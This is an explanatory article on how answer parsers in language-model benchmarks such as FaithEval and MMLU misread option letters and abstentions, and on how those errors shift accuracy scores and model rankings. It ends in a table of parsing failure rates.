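# Scoring errors in faithfulness benchmarks: reading option letters and detecting abstention by phrase matching

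## How a model's written answer becomes a faithfulness score

A language model shows contextual faithfulness when it answers a question from the text supplied with it, even where that text contradicts what the model learned in training, and declines to answer when the text holds no answer. This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. Fetching documents serves little purpose if the model answers from memory instead or invents what they don't contain. Researchers measure contextual faithfulness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Each question comes with a passage of text (the context) and an entry in an answer key that records what a faithful model should reply. Models reply in free prose, so a short program called a parser converts each response into a form that can be compared with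 the key, such as an option letter or a label showing that the model declined. Parsers make mistakes, so a published faithfulness score reflects their errors as well as the model's.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer. *RFEval* (2026), for example, tests this by presenting models with counterfactual reasoning.

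### The FaithEval benchmark

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4,900 questions that test contextual faithfulness under three conditions. In the unanswerable task (2,400 items), the context is related to the question but lacks the fact needed to answer it. One question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009. The passage gives the share of people who drove alone in 2009, but it gives the shares for carpooling (12.8%) and transit (3.5%) only for 2015. The faithful answer is "unknown", but a model that applies the 2015 figures to 2009 answers "carpooling".

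The inconsistent task (1,500 items) combines documents that support different answers. For a question about the tiger in *Life of Pi*, one document gives the animal's name as Richard Parker and another gives it as William Shakespeare, and the model should report a conflict. The counterfactual task (1,000 items) consists of multiple-choice questions on school science, each with a passage that supports a false option. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. According to its passage, lodestones attract wood and Scandinavian shipbuilders worked with magnetized timber, so the expected choice is "Wood is magnetic", even though "Wood is buoyant" is also an option.

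Ming and colleagues produced these contexts with a language model, GPT-4o. For the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, they started from ten existing datasets that pair questions with passages, on subjects from news to biomedicine. GPT-4o made questions unanswerable by going through each passage sentence by sentence and removing or replacing whatever mentioned the answer, while leaving most of the text unchanged. For the inconsistent contexts, it invented a new answer and rewrote the passage to support it. The researchers then placed the rewritten passage beside the original. The science questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school questions without passages. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs based on it, including some that serve only as distraction.

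A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked that each context supported the expected answer and no other. For the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, three paid annotators judged the same two conditions, and the majority decided. The annotators agreed more than 98% of the time on the unanswerable items. The counterfactual items got a weaker check, a search for the words of the answer in the passage, which Ming and colleagues describe in two ways. In one, every word of the answer has to appear, and the filter leaves the 1,000 items. In the other, the whole answer phrase has to appear, only 68.9% of contexts pass, and most models show the same drop in accuracy on that subset. A passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it. In the tree-branch item, the published excerpt ties magnetism to floating mainly through a closing remark about "an extra layer of intrigue". Still, people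 gave the answer in the key on 95% of a held-out subset, so the key is probably right for most items. Where the key is wrong, a sensible response counts as a model error even if the parser reads it correctly.

The prompt for all three tasks tells the model to give the exact answer and to use only the information in the context. For the unanswerable task, it also says the answer should be "unknown" if the context has no information. For the inconsistent task, it says the answer should be "conflict" if the context contains conflicting information or several answers. The counterfactual task gets no extra instruction. A response counts as correct if it mentions the expected answer.

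### From prompt to score

For the Dallas item, a script joins the instructions, the passage and the question into one prompt and sends it to the model. By default, Ming and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero, so the model always picks the most probable next word. Suppose the response reads, "The passage gives no 2009 figures for carpooling or transit, so the answer is unknown." The parser searches this text for the word "unknown" and finds it. Because the answer key also holds "unknown", the script records a 1. The model's accuracy is the average of the 1s and 0s for all items in the task.

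A parser that accepts only the word "unknown" can mis-score other wordings. If the model had written, "The passage does not report how many people carpooled or took transit in 2009," it would have declined the question just as plainly, but the parser would record a 0 because the word is missing. The parser would record a 1 for "Carpooling. The exact 2009 share is unknown, but it was well ahead of transit," because that answer contains the word, even though it makes the mistake the item is meant to test for.

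In symbols, let *r*ᵢ be the response to question *i*, *k*ᵢ the entry in the answer key, *P* the parser and *n* the number of questions. Then

score = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ [ *P*(*r*ᵢ) = *k*ᵢ ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the parser's output matches the key and 0 if it does not. The model enters this formula only through its responses, and the responses enter only through *P*. A change of parser can therefore move the score while the model stays exactly as it was. The effect is sometimes large: Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, scores 7.4% on the unanswerable task if only "unknown" counts and 25.3% under a longer list of phrases.

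The same dependence also affects results that appear to describe the models themselves. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no context and 47.5% when given a context that argued for a false option. Ming and colleagues take the drop as evidence of unfaithfulness, and grading alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Still, the exact figure depends on how well the parser handles both forms of the expected multiple-choice answer, a letter and a phrase. Ming and colleagues also found higher accuracy on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks when they asked for a brief answer followed by step-by-step reasoning. Better reading of the context may well explain most of the gain, but a longer response also has more chances to include the expected word, and the published comparison does not separate the two causes.

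Evaluators still use FaithEval despite this. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that includes FaithEval among its hallucination tests and has been used to assess more than 50 models. It counts 4,992 FaithEval items, which fits the release on Hugging Face. That release, Salesforce's *FaithEval Benchmark*, lists 2,490 unanswerable items, slightly more than the round figure in the FaithEval paper. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) names FaithEval among the representative benchmarks of faithfulness to context.

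Human grading is hard to do at this scale. A person who spends thirty seconds on each response needs about 42 hours to grade one model on FaithEval. The full set of aiXamine tests has 208,324 prompts, which would take roughly 1,700 hours per model at the same pace. A string search can grade either set almost instantly and at almost no cost, whereas an LLM judge (a language model prompted to do the grading) adds a model call for every response. A program also gives the same response the same grade every time, so two laboratories that share a parser can compare their numbers, while human graders disagree with one another and become less consistent over a long day. But a program also repeats its errors. If a model habitually declines in words that the parser does not recognise, the parser will misgrade those responses throughout the benchmark, and adding questions will not remove the error.

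Outsiders can rarely check how far this has happened. Deniz and colleagues complain that many evaluations publish neither their parsing methods nor the responses they collected.

### What a response can do and what a parser can get wrong

A response to a benchmark question can be correct, wrong, an abstention or unreadable. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer or the context doesn't give it. A response is unreadable if the parser finds neither an answer nor an abstention in it. This may happen when the model breaks off early, repeats itself until it hits the length limit or discusses every option without choosing one. Whether a response is unreadable depends on the parser as well as the text, so a person may easily understand a response that a simple text search can't classify.

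Whether a model should abstain depends on the item. Abstaining is correct on the Dallas question, but it is an error on the tree-branch question, where the context supplies an answer. Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark around this difference. They put each question to a model twice, once with a sufficient context and once with the key information removed. They measured over-answering, the share of insufficient contexts on which the model answers anyway, and over-abstention, the share of sufficient contexts on which it declines. Most of the 39 models they tested lean towards over-answering, but the rates vary widely. Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode answered on 85% of the insufficient contexts and declined on 1% of the sufficient ones, while Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered on 12% of the insufficient contexts and declined on 48% of the sufficient ones.

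Their formal scheme sorts responses into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers, with no category for unreadable responses. Read literally, it would count an unreadable response as wrong, because the response does not match the key, and as over-answering if the context is insufficient. Other evaluators adopt such a rule explicitly. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), which tests language models on traditional Chinese fortune-telling and is not a faithfulness benchmark, scores invalid answers as wrong and warns readers not to treat the resulting accuracies as a neutral ranking of capability. The warning is apt because the rule penalizes a correct answer in an invalid format as much as a wrong answer.

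Parsers make two kinds of error. They miss something that is in the response, as when a search for "unknown" misses an abstention worded differently, or they report something that is not there, as when the same search counts the carpooling answer as an abstention. Misreading an option letter involves both errors, because a parser that returns A for a response that chose C misses the C and reports an A that the model never picked.

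Three ratios describe how often this happens. Comparing the parser's output with human labels on a sample of responses gives all three. The invented counts below are for a parser that looks for abstentions in 1,000 responses, of which 150 actually abstain.

| | Parser reports an abstention | Parser reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response abstains | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Response does not abstain | 85 | 765 | 850 |
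| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real abstentions that the parser finds, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly does not report as abstentions, here 765 of 850, also 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are true, here 135 of 220, or 61%. Misses lower recall, and false reports lower both specificity and precision. The same ratios work for option letters, with "the response chooses C" in place of "the response abstains".

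Precision comes out so much lower because the responses that do not abstain are far more numerous, and a 10% error rate among 850 responses yields many more mistakes than the same rate among 150. The measured abstention rate suffers accordingly:

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

With the counts in the table, this gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.22, so the parser reports an abstention rate of 22% when the true rate is 15%. Abstaining is the only correct behaviour on FaithEval's unanswerable task, so the measured rate there is the model's accuracy.

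A true abstention rate of 15% is plausible. The figures of Zhang and colleagues, taken at face value, imply that rate for Qwen3-1.7B on insufficient contexts, while Olmo-3-7B-Instruct abstained on about 88% of them. If the parser in the table graded the Olmo model with the same recall and specificity, its precision would rise to nearly 99%, but it would report an abstention rate of only about 80%. The parser would therefore overstate the weaker model's rate by seven points and understate the stronger model's by almost eight, shrinking the gap between them from 73 points to 58.

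## Reading the chosen option from the first letter

FaithEval's counterfactual questions have lettered options, as do many general knowledge tests, such as MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. To grade a response, a program has to identify which option the model chose, and a program that does only this is called an extractor. The simplest extractors use first-letter extraction, which takes the first character of the response, or the first letter that names an option, as the model's choice. This works when the model replies with only a letter, but it can fail when the model replies in sentences, partly because the English word "A" looks the same as the label of the first option.

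### Six rules for finding the letter

The patterns below are regular expressions, a notation for describing strings of text. `[A-D]` matches any one capital letter from A to D, `^` marks the start of the response, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. The pattern `\b[A-D]\b` therefore matches one of these letters only when it stands alone, so it matches the B in "option B" but not the B in "Because".

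- First character, `^[A-D]`: the program looks at the opening character and ignores the rest.
- First capital that names an option, `[A-D]`: the program takes the first match anywhere, even inside a word.
- First standalone option letter, `\b[A-D]\b`: the program takes the first match that is a word by itself.
- Letter after an anchor, `[Aa]nswer[: ]+(is )?[A-D]\b`: an anchor is a phrase that announces the answer, and this pattern accepts "Answer: B" and "the answer is B".
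- Last standalone option letter, `\b[A-D]\b`: the pattern is the same as for the first standalone letter, but the program takes the last match.
- Mention of the option's text: the program searches the response for the wording of each option, in capitals or lower case, and returns the option whose wording it finds.

Suppose FaithEval's tree-branch question lists "Wood is magnetic", the answer its passage supports, as option B and "Wood is buoyant" as option C, so the key is B. The table applies the six rules to six possible responses. Its second column gives the option a person would say the response chooses, and "none" means the rule finds no answer.

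| Response | Actual choice | First character | First capital | First standalone letter | Letter after anchor | Last standalone letter | Option's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | B | B | none | B | none |
| Answer: B | B | A | A | B | B | B | none |
| A careful reading supports B | B | A | A | A | none | B | none |
| B is tempting, but the passage supports C | C | B | B | B | none | C | none |
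| The answer is B. D contradicts the text | B | none | B | B | B | D | none |
| Wood is magnetic | B | none | none | none | none | none | B |

Every rule can extract the choice from a bare letter except the two that need more text, either an anchor or the option's wording. The first-character and first-capital rules fail on "Answer: B" because "Answer" begins with an A. Requiring a standalone letter fixes this, but that rule still fails on "A careful reading supports B" because the article "A" is also a standalone letter. The anchor rule finds nothing in that response because "supports" is not one of its anchors.

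In the fourth response, the model mentions B only to reject it. All three rules that take the first letter return B, and because B is the correct answer, the model gets a point for choosing C. The last-letter rule correctly returns C here but fails on the fifth response, where the model states its answer and then dismisses D. The first-character rule also fails on the fifth response, because it finds only the T of "The". The sixth response contains no option letter, so only the search for the option's text can identify the answer.

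The last-letter rule reads four of the six responses correctly, more than any other rule, but the first-standalone-letter rule, which reads only three correctly, gives a more accurate score. A person would credit the model with five correct answers, while the first-standalone-letter rule credits it with four and the last-letter rule with three. The first-standalone-letter rule wrongly credits the fourth response, which offsets one of the correct answers it misses. A score close to the true one is therefore weak evidence that a parser reads responses well.

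Searching for the option's text causes a different problem when a response names two options. "The passage claims that wood is magnetic, but wood is buoyant" contains the wording of both B and C, so the search returns two answers. A program can avoid the tie by searching only for the wording of the key, but then it marks this response correct even though the model rejected the passage's claim. FaithEval's stated criterion, that a response is correct if it mentions the expected answer, allows this error. A model that rejects a false passage will often restate the passage's claim first, so the error affects the responses that the counterfactual task is meant to catch. Searching for exact wording also misses paraphrases such as "the branch has magnetic properties".

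### How evaluators combine the rules

Several evaluations from 2026 try a sequence of rules and stop at the first one that succeeds. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a cautious sequence for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. Its extractor first looks for letters beside the word "answer" and takes the last one. If it finds none, it looks for letters in braces or bold type, but accepts one only if it is the only match, since a model may also bold a letter it isn't choosing. A letter with no such marker counts only if it is the entire response, as in "A" or "A.". On the six responses in the table, this sequence would read three correctly and return nothing for the other three.

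Requiring punctuation after the letter also keeps the article "A" from being read as an option. The extractor in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) looks for an opening letter followed by punctuation, or a marker such as "B)" or "B:". If it finds neither, it accepts a letter that is alone on the first line. Of 345,600 responses to a multilingual version of MMLU, the punctuation patterns matched 94.1% and the first-line rule matched 4.3%, which left 1.5% with no readable option. The matched percentages include any responses where the extractor found a letter the model had not chosen. For example, if a model copied out the list of options before choosing, the first marker in its response would be "A)".

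Other sequences have more fallback steps. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as graders, scans from the end of the response so that a final choice overrides earlier deliberation. Its extractor first looks for a letter in a box (a typesetting command that mathematicians use to mark a final answer), then tries phrases such as "the answer is". Later, it takes the last A, B, C or D, and as a last resort it converts a digit from 1 to 4 into a letter. The early steps would handle the fourth and fifth responses in the table, but the digit conversion could turn "2 documents support this" into option B.

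*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) provides some evidence of how far evaluators can trust an anchor. Lyu's extractor reads a letter only where a response states it explicitly, for instance in a box or after "the answer is". Two language models, with a third to settle disagreements, then read 2,720 of the same responses without seeing the answer key or the extractor's output. No person checked their readings. Where the extractor had taken a letter after "answer is", the language models found the same letter in 98.8% of 491 responses from models before reinforcement learning and 96.8% of 247 responses from models after it. Agreement was lower where the letter followed "Answer:" in the trained models' responses, at 84.0% of only 50 responses.

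The extractor also missed answers. It found none in 388 of the 2,720 responses, but the language models found one in about seven out of ten of those. Looser patterns would recover some of the missed answers, but they can also extract answers from responses that state none. An extractor from Lyu's pilot study, which accepted any token after "answer is" or an equals sign, made this error in 10.0% of the outputs of one untrained model.

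Ignoring case is also risky, because the word "a" can then be read as option A. Lyu transcribed a rule of this kind from the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical models. If the rule finds neither "answer is" nor "choice is", it takes the last standalone letter from A to E, whether uppercase or lowercase. It would therefore read a response ending "so I pick B, which is a surprise" as choosing A.

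Some evaluators accept an option's wording as well as its letter. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, accepts the letter, the exact answer text or both, and its grading function tries to account for negation. The researchers built this function after seeing correct answers marked wrong because of their format. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, sometimes adapts the patterns it uses to find answers to the way a particular model usually responds. This may let it read more of that model's responses, but two models in the same ranking may then have been scored with different parsers.

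### Two documented misreadings

Lyu studied how much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning is only a change in answer format, and an appendix to the study shows how the first-character rule can fail in practice. Lyu's program scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the first character of the extracted answer with the key. This is harmless if the extractor returns "B" or "B) 5 m/s". But one extractor, copied from the training code of Open-Reasoner-Zero, looks for an answer in a box and returns the whole response if there is no box. The first character then comes from the first word of the response, so a response that opens with "Answer" counts as option A.

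Lyu ran this extractor on 33,000 outputs from 11 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. It returned a whole response of more than 40 characters for 78.76% of the base models' outputs and 49.67% of the outputs of models trained further by reinforcement learning. The first character of that long text matched the key and earned a point in 6.99% of the base models' outputs and 4.61% of the trained models' outputs. A second extractor searches for the box in the same way but returns nothing when there isn't one. The two extractors gave the same grade on every item with exact matching, but on only 94.31% of items with first-character scoring. The remaining 5.69% equals the average of the two rates, weighted by the five base and six trained models, so these points seem to explain the whole disagreement.

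The two shares cover every point earned through a first character, including those from responses that didn't open with "Answer". Some of these points were probably deserved, since a model may begin with "B) 5 m/s" and never use a box. Lyu also chose to apply the extractor to whole responses, while the original training code applies it only to text inside a pair of answer tags. The shares therefore don't apply to the scores that Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers published.

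First-character scoring can also make an extractor look more successful than it is. On outputs from Mistral-7B-v0.1, the extractor with the whole-response fallback returned text beginning with an option letter 66.2% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the one without it. An evaluator who checked only the extraction rate, the share of responses in which a parser finds any answer, would prefer the extractor with the fallback, even though most of its answers were the first letters of ordinary text or of choices it had found by chance.

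The same fallback produced an improvement in a 100-question pilot with Llama-3.1-8B and a trained version of it. Neither model wrote a readable box, so the extractor that needs one showed no change. The extractor that falls back on the whole response showed a 5-point gain for the trained model (95% interval 1 to 10), which came entirely from reading the first character of a response as the chosen option.

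The last-letter rule caused a much larger error in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which trained several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the original versions. The prompts asked for a new line reading "The answer is" followed by a letter, but the scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took its letter from the explanation. The error did not affect models that stopped after answering.

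On one test set, the rule produced an apparent advantage of 29.8 points for the trained model. For comparison, changing only the random seed in training moved the researchers' main accuracy score by 7.7 points, more than any effect of training data or method they had measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that the artifact disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first, although they don't give the difference that remained. The rule penalized the original model for writing more after its answer, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it answered worse.

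### Scoring the first token instead of the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. First-token scoring uses these probabilities instead of a written response. The evaluator gives the model a question, compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the response, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. The method takes little compute, needs no parser and gives a letter for every question.

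First-token scoring is easily confused with first-letter extraction, which fails by misreading text that the model wrote. First-token scoring may instead return a letter that the model would never have written. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% as the first token, "C" 4% and "A" 3%. First-token scoring returns C because it is the most probable option letter, but if the model wrote out its answer, it might begin with "Sure!" and then choose A.

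Two studies from 2024 measured how often this happens. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the first-token choice with the written answer for six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families. They used MMLU and 414 opinion-survey questions, and presented each survey question ten times with the options in a different order each time. To read the written answers to the survey questions, they trained a classifier on human-labelled responses. It agreed with the human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for plain string matching.

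On the survey questions, the first token and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the figure fell to 13.3% for the largest. Some of the disagreement came from refusals to give an opinion on a sensitive subject, which the first-token method could record as a chosen option. But disagreement was also common on MMLU, where it ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model. That model scored 34.9% when graded on its first token and 41.0% when graded on its written answer.

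Wang and colleagues also varied the instructions. Asking the model to start with a single letter, rather than just to select an option, reduced the disagreement for five of the six models. Showing an example of the format was less successful. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the largest Llama 2 model then gave C the highest first-token probability on about 85% of the survey questions, up from 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

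The second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that the first-token choice and the written answer disagreed on anywhere from 10.2% of MMLU questions for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma-7b, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its first token usually wasn't the letter it chose. Its accuracy was 30.2% by first token, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% by written answer. Scoring Gemma's third token, where the letter usually came, made its choices slightly more stable when the researchers changed the wording or reordered the options, but the written answers were more stable still.

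For the Mistral model, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, 53.2% and 53.6%, so first-token scoring can work when a model begins its answer with a letter. Reading the text can also produce errors. The two studies report the same first-token score for the smallest Llama 2 model but different written-answer scores, 41.0% and 43.1%. All of these models are now old, so we can learn little about current systems from the exact rates.

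Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that the problem is broader than polite openings. They gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its closing instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer the question correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the evaluation program compared the probabilities of those five numbers at the first token.

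The models often started by answering the quoted question instead. On one set of 120 prompts, the most probable first token for Qwen3-4B was an answer letter in 118 cases and a permitted number in none. A letter still came first in 58 of the 60 cases where the note concerned an unrelated passage, so the note giving the answer away was not the only reason. On a separate set of 64 questions, the five numbers together typically held about three parts in a quadrillion of Qwen3-4B's probability. The program still returned a forecast because it rescaled the five probabilities to add up to one, which hid how small they had been.

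To find the cause, Guo and colleagues removed the instruction to answer with a letter from the quoted question. The share of prompts on which a letter came first then fell from at least 95% to zero on all three Qwen3 models in the main comparison. By contrast, Mistral-7B often put a blank space first because its prompt format left out a separator, and Falcon-7B never put an answer letter first, producing spaces and line breaks instead. Llama-3-8B sometimes favoured "A" as the article beginning a remark such as "A clever question!" rather than as an answer letter. First-letter rules misread "A careful reading supports B" because of the same ambiguity.

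Starting the reply for the model largely fixed the problem of scoring the wrong position. The researchers added "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the next token. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the AUC of the forecasts rose from 0.49 to 0.62. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a slightly larger squared error than always guessing 50%. This suggests that the scorer now read the intended answer, but that the answer wasn't very good.

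The experiment tested forecasts rather than faithfulness to a passage, but other evaluation software uses similar prompts. Guo and colleagues found that in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, 27 of 131 configurations for language-model graders quote a lettered question and take the first A or B in the grader's reply as its verdict. If the grader began by answering the quoted question, the program could record that answer as the verdict.

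### What a fixed answer format solves

A prompt can ask the model to finish with a line such as "The answer is B", so that the parser can read the letter from that line. If the model follows the request, the parser will not mistake the article "A", a rejected option or a letter in an explanation after the answer for the chosen option. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) asks for such a phrase and takes its last occurrence, so a model that reconsiders is scored on its later answer. When the pattern fails to match, the evaluation passes the response to a language model.

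Models don't always follow the requested format. *Medmarks* found that small models and models trained on medical text were the most likely to ignore it, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. In the Greek study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the released Qwen model left out the requested line in 24% of responses. A model based on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B left it out in 70% of responses, which fell to 26% after further training on the format. Three copies of another model, trained identically except for the random seed, left it out in 3%, 10% and 41% of responses. Two versions of the same model can therefore omit the line at different rates, and a parser that depends on the line will treat them differently.

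The omissions also varied by subject. Before the extra format training, the Gpt-OSS model skipped the line on 35% of mathematics questions and 83% of commonsense questions. On mathematics, its accuracy was 74.6% over all responses and 92.2% over those that included the line. Some of that difference may arise because the model was more likely to include the line on easier questions, so the higher figure isn't a score corrected for the omissions. Reinforcement learning later reduced the Qwen model's omission rate from 24% to 2.5%.

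Evaluators also have to decide how strictly to enforce the format. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) asks models to reply in the form "Answer: A" or "Answer: ABSTAIN" and considers three parsers. The strict parser accepts only the exact form, so it measures whether a model follows the format as well as which answer it chooses, and it can reject a clear response over a small variation. The main results use a more tolerant parser, which allows variations in the marker but still requires a listed letter or the word ABSTAIN and rejects answers in free prose. A third parser reuses the label saved when the model generated its response, if there is one. The paper uses this parser and the strict one only to check how much the results depend on parsing.

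Asking for only a letter makes the response easier to read but can change the answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 fine-tuned models they compared did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked 300 of the same questions again and allowed only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. On logic questions, the original model's score fell to 29.6% with the letter-only prompt, below the 33% expected from guessing. They concluded that the letter-only format was fair for the commonsense questions but not for the logic ones.

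FaithEval's counterfactual task doesn't specify a final line, so a model may reasonably give a letter, the option's wording or a full sentence. An evaluator can add a format instruction to read the responses more reliably, but the scores then come from a different prompt and may not be comparable with the published ones.

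## How misread letters change accuracy and model comparisons

When a parser misreads option letters, the effect on a model's score depends on two rates. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions on which its response chooses the correct option. Let *s* be the chance that the parser credits a correct response and *f* the chance that it credits an incorrect one. Correct responses then contribute *a* · *s* to the score and incorrect ones contribute (1 − *a*) · *f*, so the measured accuracy *m* is

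*m* = *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · *f*.

The formula has the same form as the one for a measured abstention rate, with *s* replacing recall and *f* replacing 1 minus specificity. A perfect parser has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. *s* falls when the parser finds no letter in a correct response or returns the wrong one, and *f* rises when a misreading matches the key, for example when the parser takes the article "A" as the choice on a question whose answer is A.

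### Gaps that shrink, appear or reverse

Suppose models X and Y both answer 70% of questions correctly, and the parser never credits an incorrect response. X usually ends with a plain letter, so the parser credits 95% of its correct responses. Y answers in long sentences, and the parser credits only 75% of its correct responses. X then scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%, and Y scores 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. A leaderboard would put X 14 points ahead of Y, even though they are equally accurate.

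If the parser has the same error rates for both models, it can't create a gap like this. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives

*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) · (*s* − *f*),

so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a number below 1. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 73% and 64.5%, and their 10-point gap shrinks to 8.5. The better model still ranks first as long as *s* is larger than *f*, although a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

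Unequal rates can reverse the order of two models. If Y were correct on 75% of questions and X on 70%, Y would score 56.25% and X 66.5% at the rates in the first example. If *s* is 95% for X, Y scores lower than X whenever its own *s* is below about 88.7%, so a difference of just over six points in *s* is enough to cancel a five-point lead in accuracy.

Parser errors can raise a score as well as lower it. If a parser marks 90% of correct responses as correct (*s* = 0.90) and 10% of incorrect responses as correct (*f* = 0.10), a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, but one with a true accuracy of 25% scores 30%. Harder benchmarks produce more incorrect responses, so *f* matters more on them. On FaithEval's counterfactual task, where GPT-4o scored 47.5%, the two rates matter about equally.

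### What evaluators do with unreadable responses

Evaluators must also decide how to score a response in which the parser finds no letter. They can count it as wrong, drop it from the average, or assign it a random option. Suppose that X and Y lose points only because of unreadable responses, that each question has four options, and that unreadable responses are correct as often as readable ones. The three treatments then give the following scores.

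| Treatment | X, 95% readable | Y, 75% readable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 66.5% | 52.5% | 14 |
| Guess at random | 67.75% | 58.75% | 9 |
| Drop | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so guessing adds 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 points, to X's score and 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 points, to Y's. This narrows the false gap between them but doesn't remove it. Guessing also gives some credit to responses that contain no answer.

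Dropping unreadable responses gives the true accuracy here only because readability is unrelated to correctness. If a model tends to ramble or run out of space on hard questions, dropping removes a larger share of its incorrect responses than of its correct ones. Consider a model that is correct 70% of the time, with a parser that reads 80% of its correct responses and 60% of its incorrect ones. Of all responses, 56% are correct and readable and 18% are incorrect and readable. Dropping the rest overstates the accuracy as 0.56/0.74, or 75.7%, while counting them as wrong understates it as 56%.

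Dropping unreadable responses also means each model is scored on its own set of questions. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing two models only on questions where both responses are readable, but those questions may still be easier than the full benchmark.

Lyu counts unreadable responses as wrong, because an extractor that can skip questions could raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. This choice can reverse a comparison, as it did in Lyu's 100-question pilot with Llama-3.1-8B. The extractor found an answer in 80 of the original model's responses, 59 of them correct, and in 53 of the trained model's, 40 of them correct. If the unreadable responses count as wrong, training lowered accuracy by 19 points (95% interval 8 to 31). If they are dropped, training raised it by 1.7 points, from 73.8% to 75.5%. If they are scored as random guesses, the loss is about 12 points. Lyu attributes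 the 19-point loss to a drop in readability rather than ability, since training had moved the model's answers away from where the extractor looked.

The other pilot compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a trained version of it on 500 MMLU questions. The extractor found no answer in 45.2% of the original model's responses and 24.2% of the trained model's. The trained model's accuracy is 12.4 points higher if these responses are counted as wrong, but only 0.9 points higher if they are excluded. The larger figure is fairer if the responses stopped before reaching an answer, because the model failed those questions and learning to finish is an improvement. If they gave clear answers in a form the extractor couldn't read, most of the 12.4-point gain is weak evidence that the trained model knows more.

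Dropping outputs can also affect studies that measure something other than accuracy. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the confidence that 80 models expressed matched how often they were right. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and excluded outputs that deviated from the requested answer format. They also found that small models often ignored the instructions and that many of the resulting responses were incorrect. If the excluded outputs followed the same pattern, dropping them removed more errors from the small models' results and made those models look more accurate. This would also distort the calibration results, which compare confidence with accuracy.

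### How often parsing fails

Parsing failure rates vary widely between models and benchmarks. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured them for 36 open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. They let each model reason first and asked it to finish with "Final answer: X". The parser took whatever followed "Final answer:" and failed if it couldn't find that marker.

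The table gives the percentage of responses the parser could not read for some of these models. ARC-Challenge is the set of grade-school science questions used to build FaithEval's counterfactual task, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| SmolLM-2 360M | 6.7 | 12.2 | 43.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6 | 94.1 | 83.0 |
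| EuroLLM 22B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3 1B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.1 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
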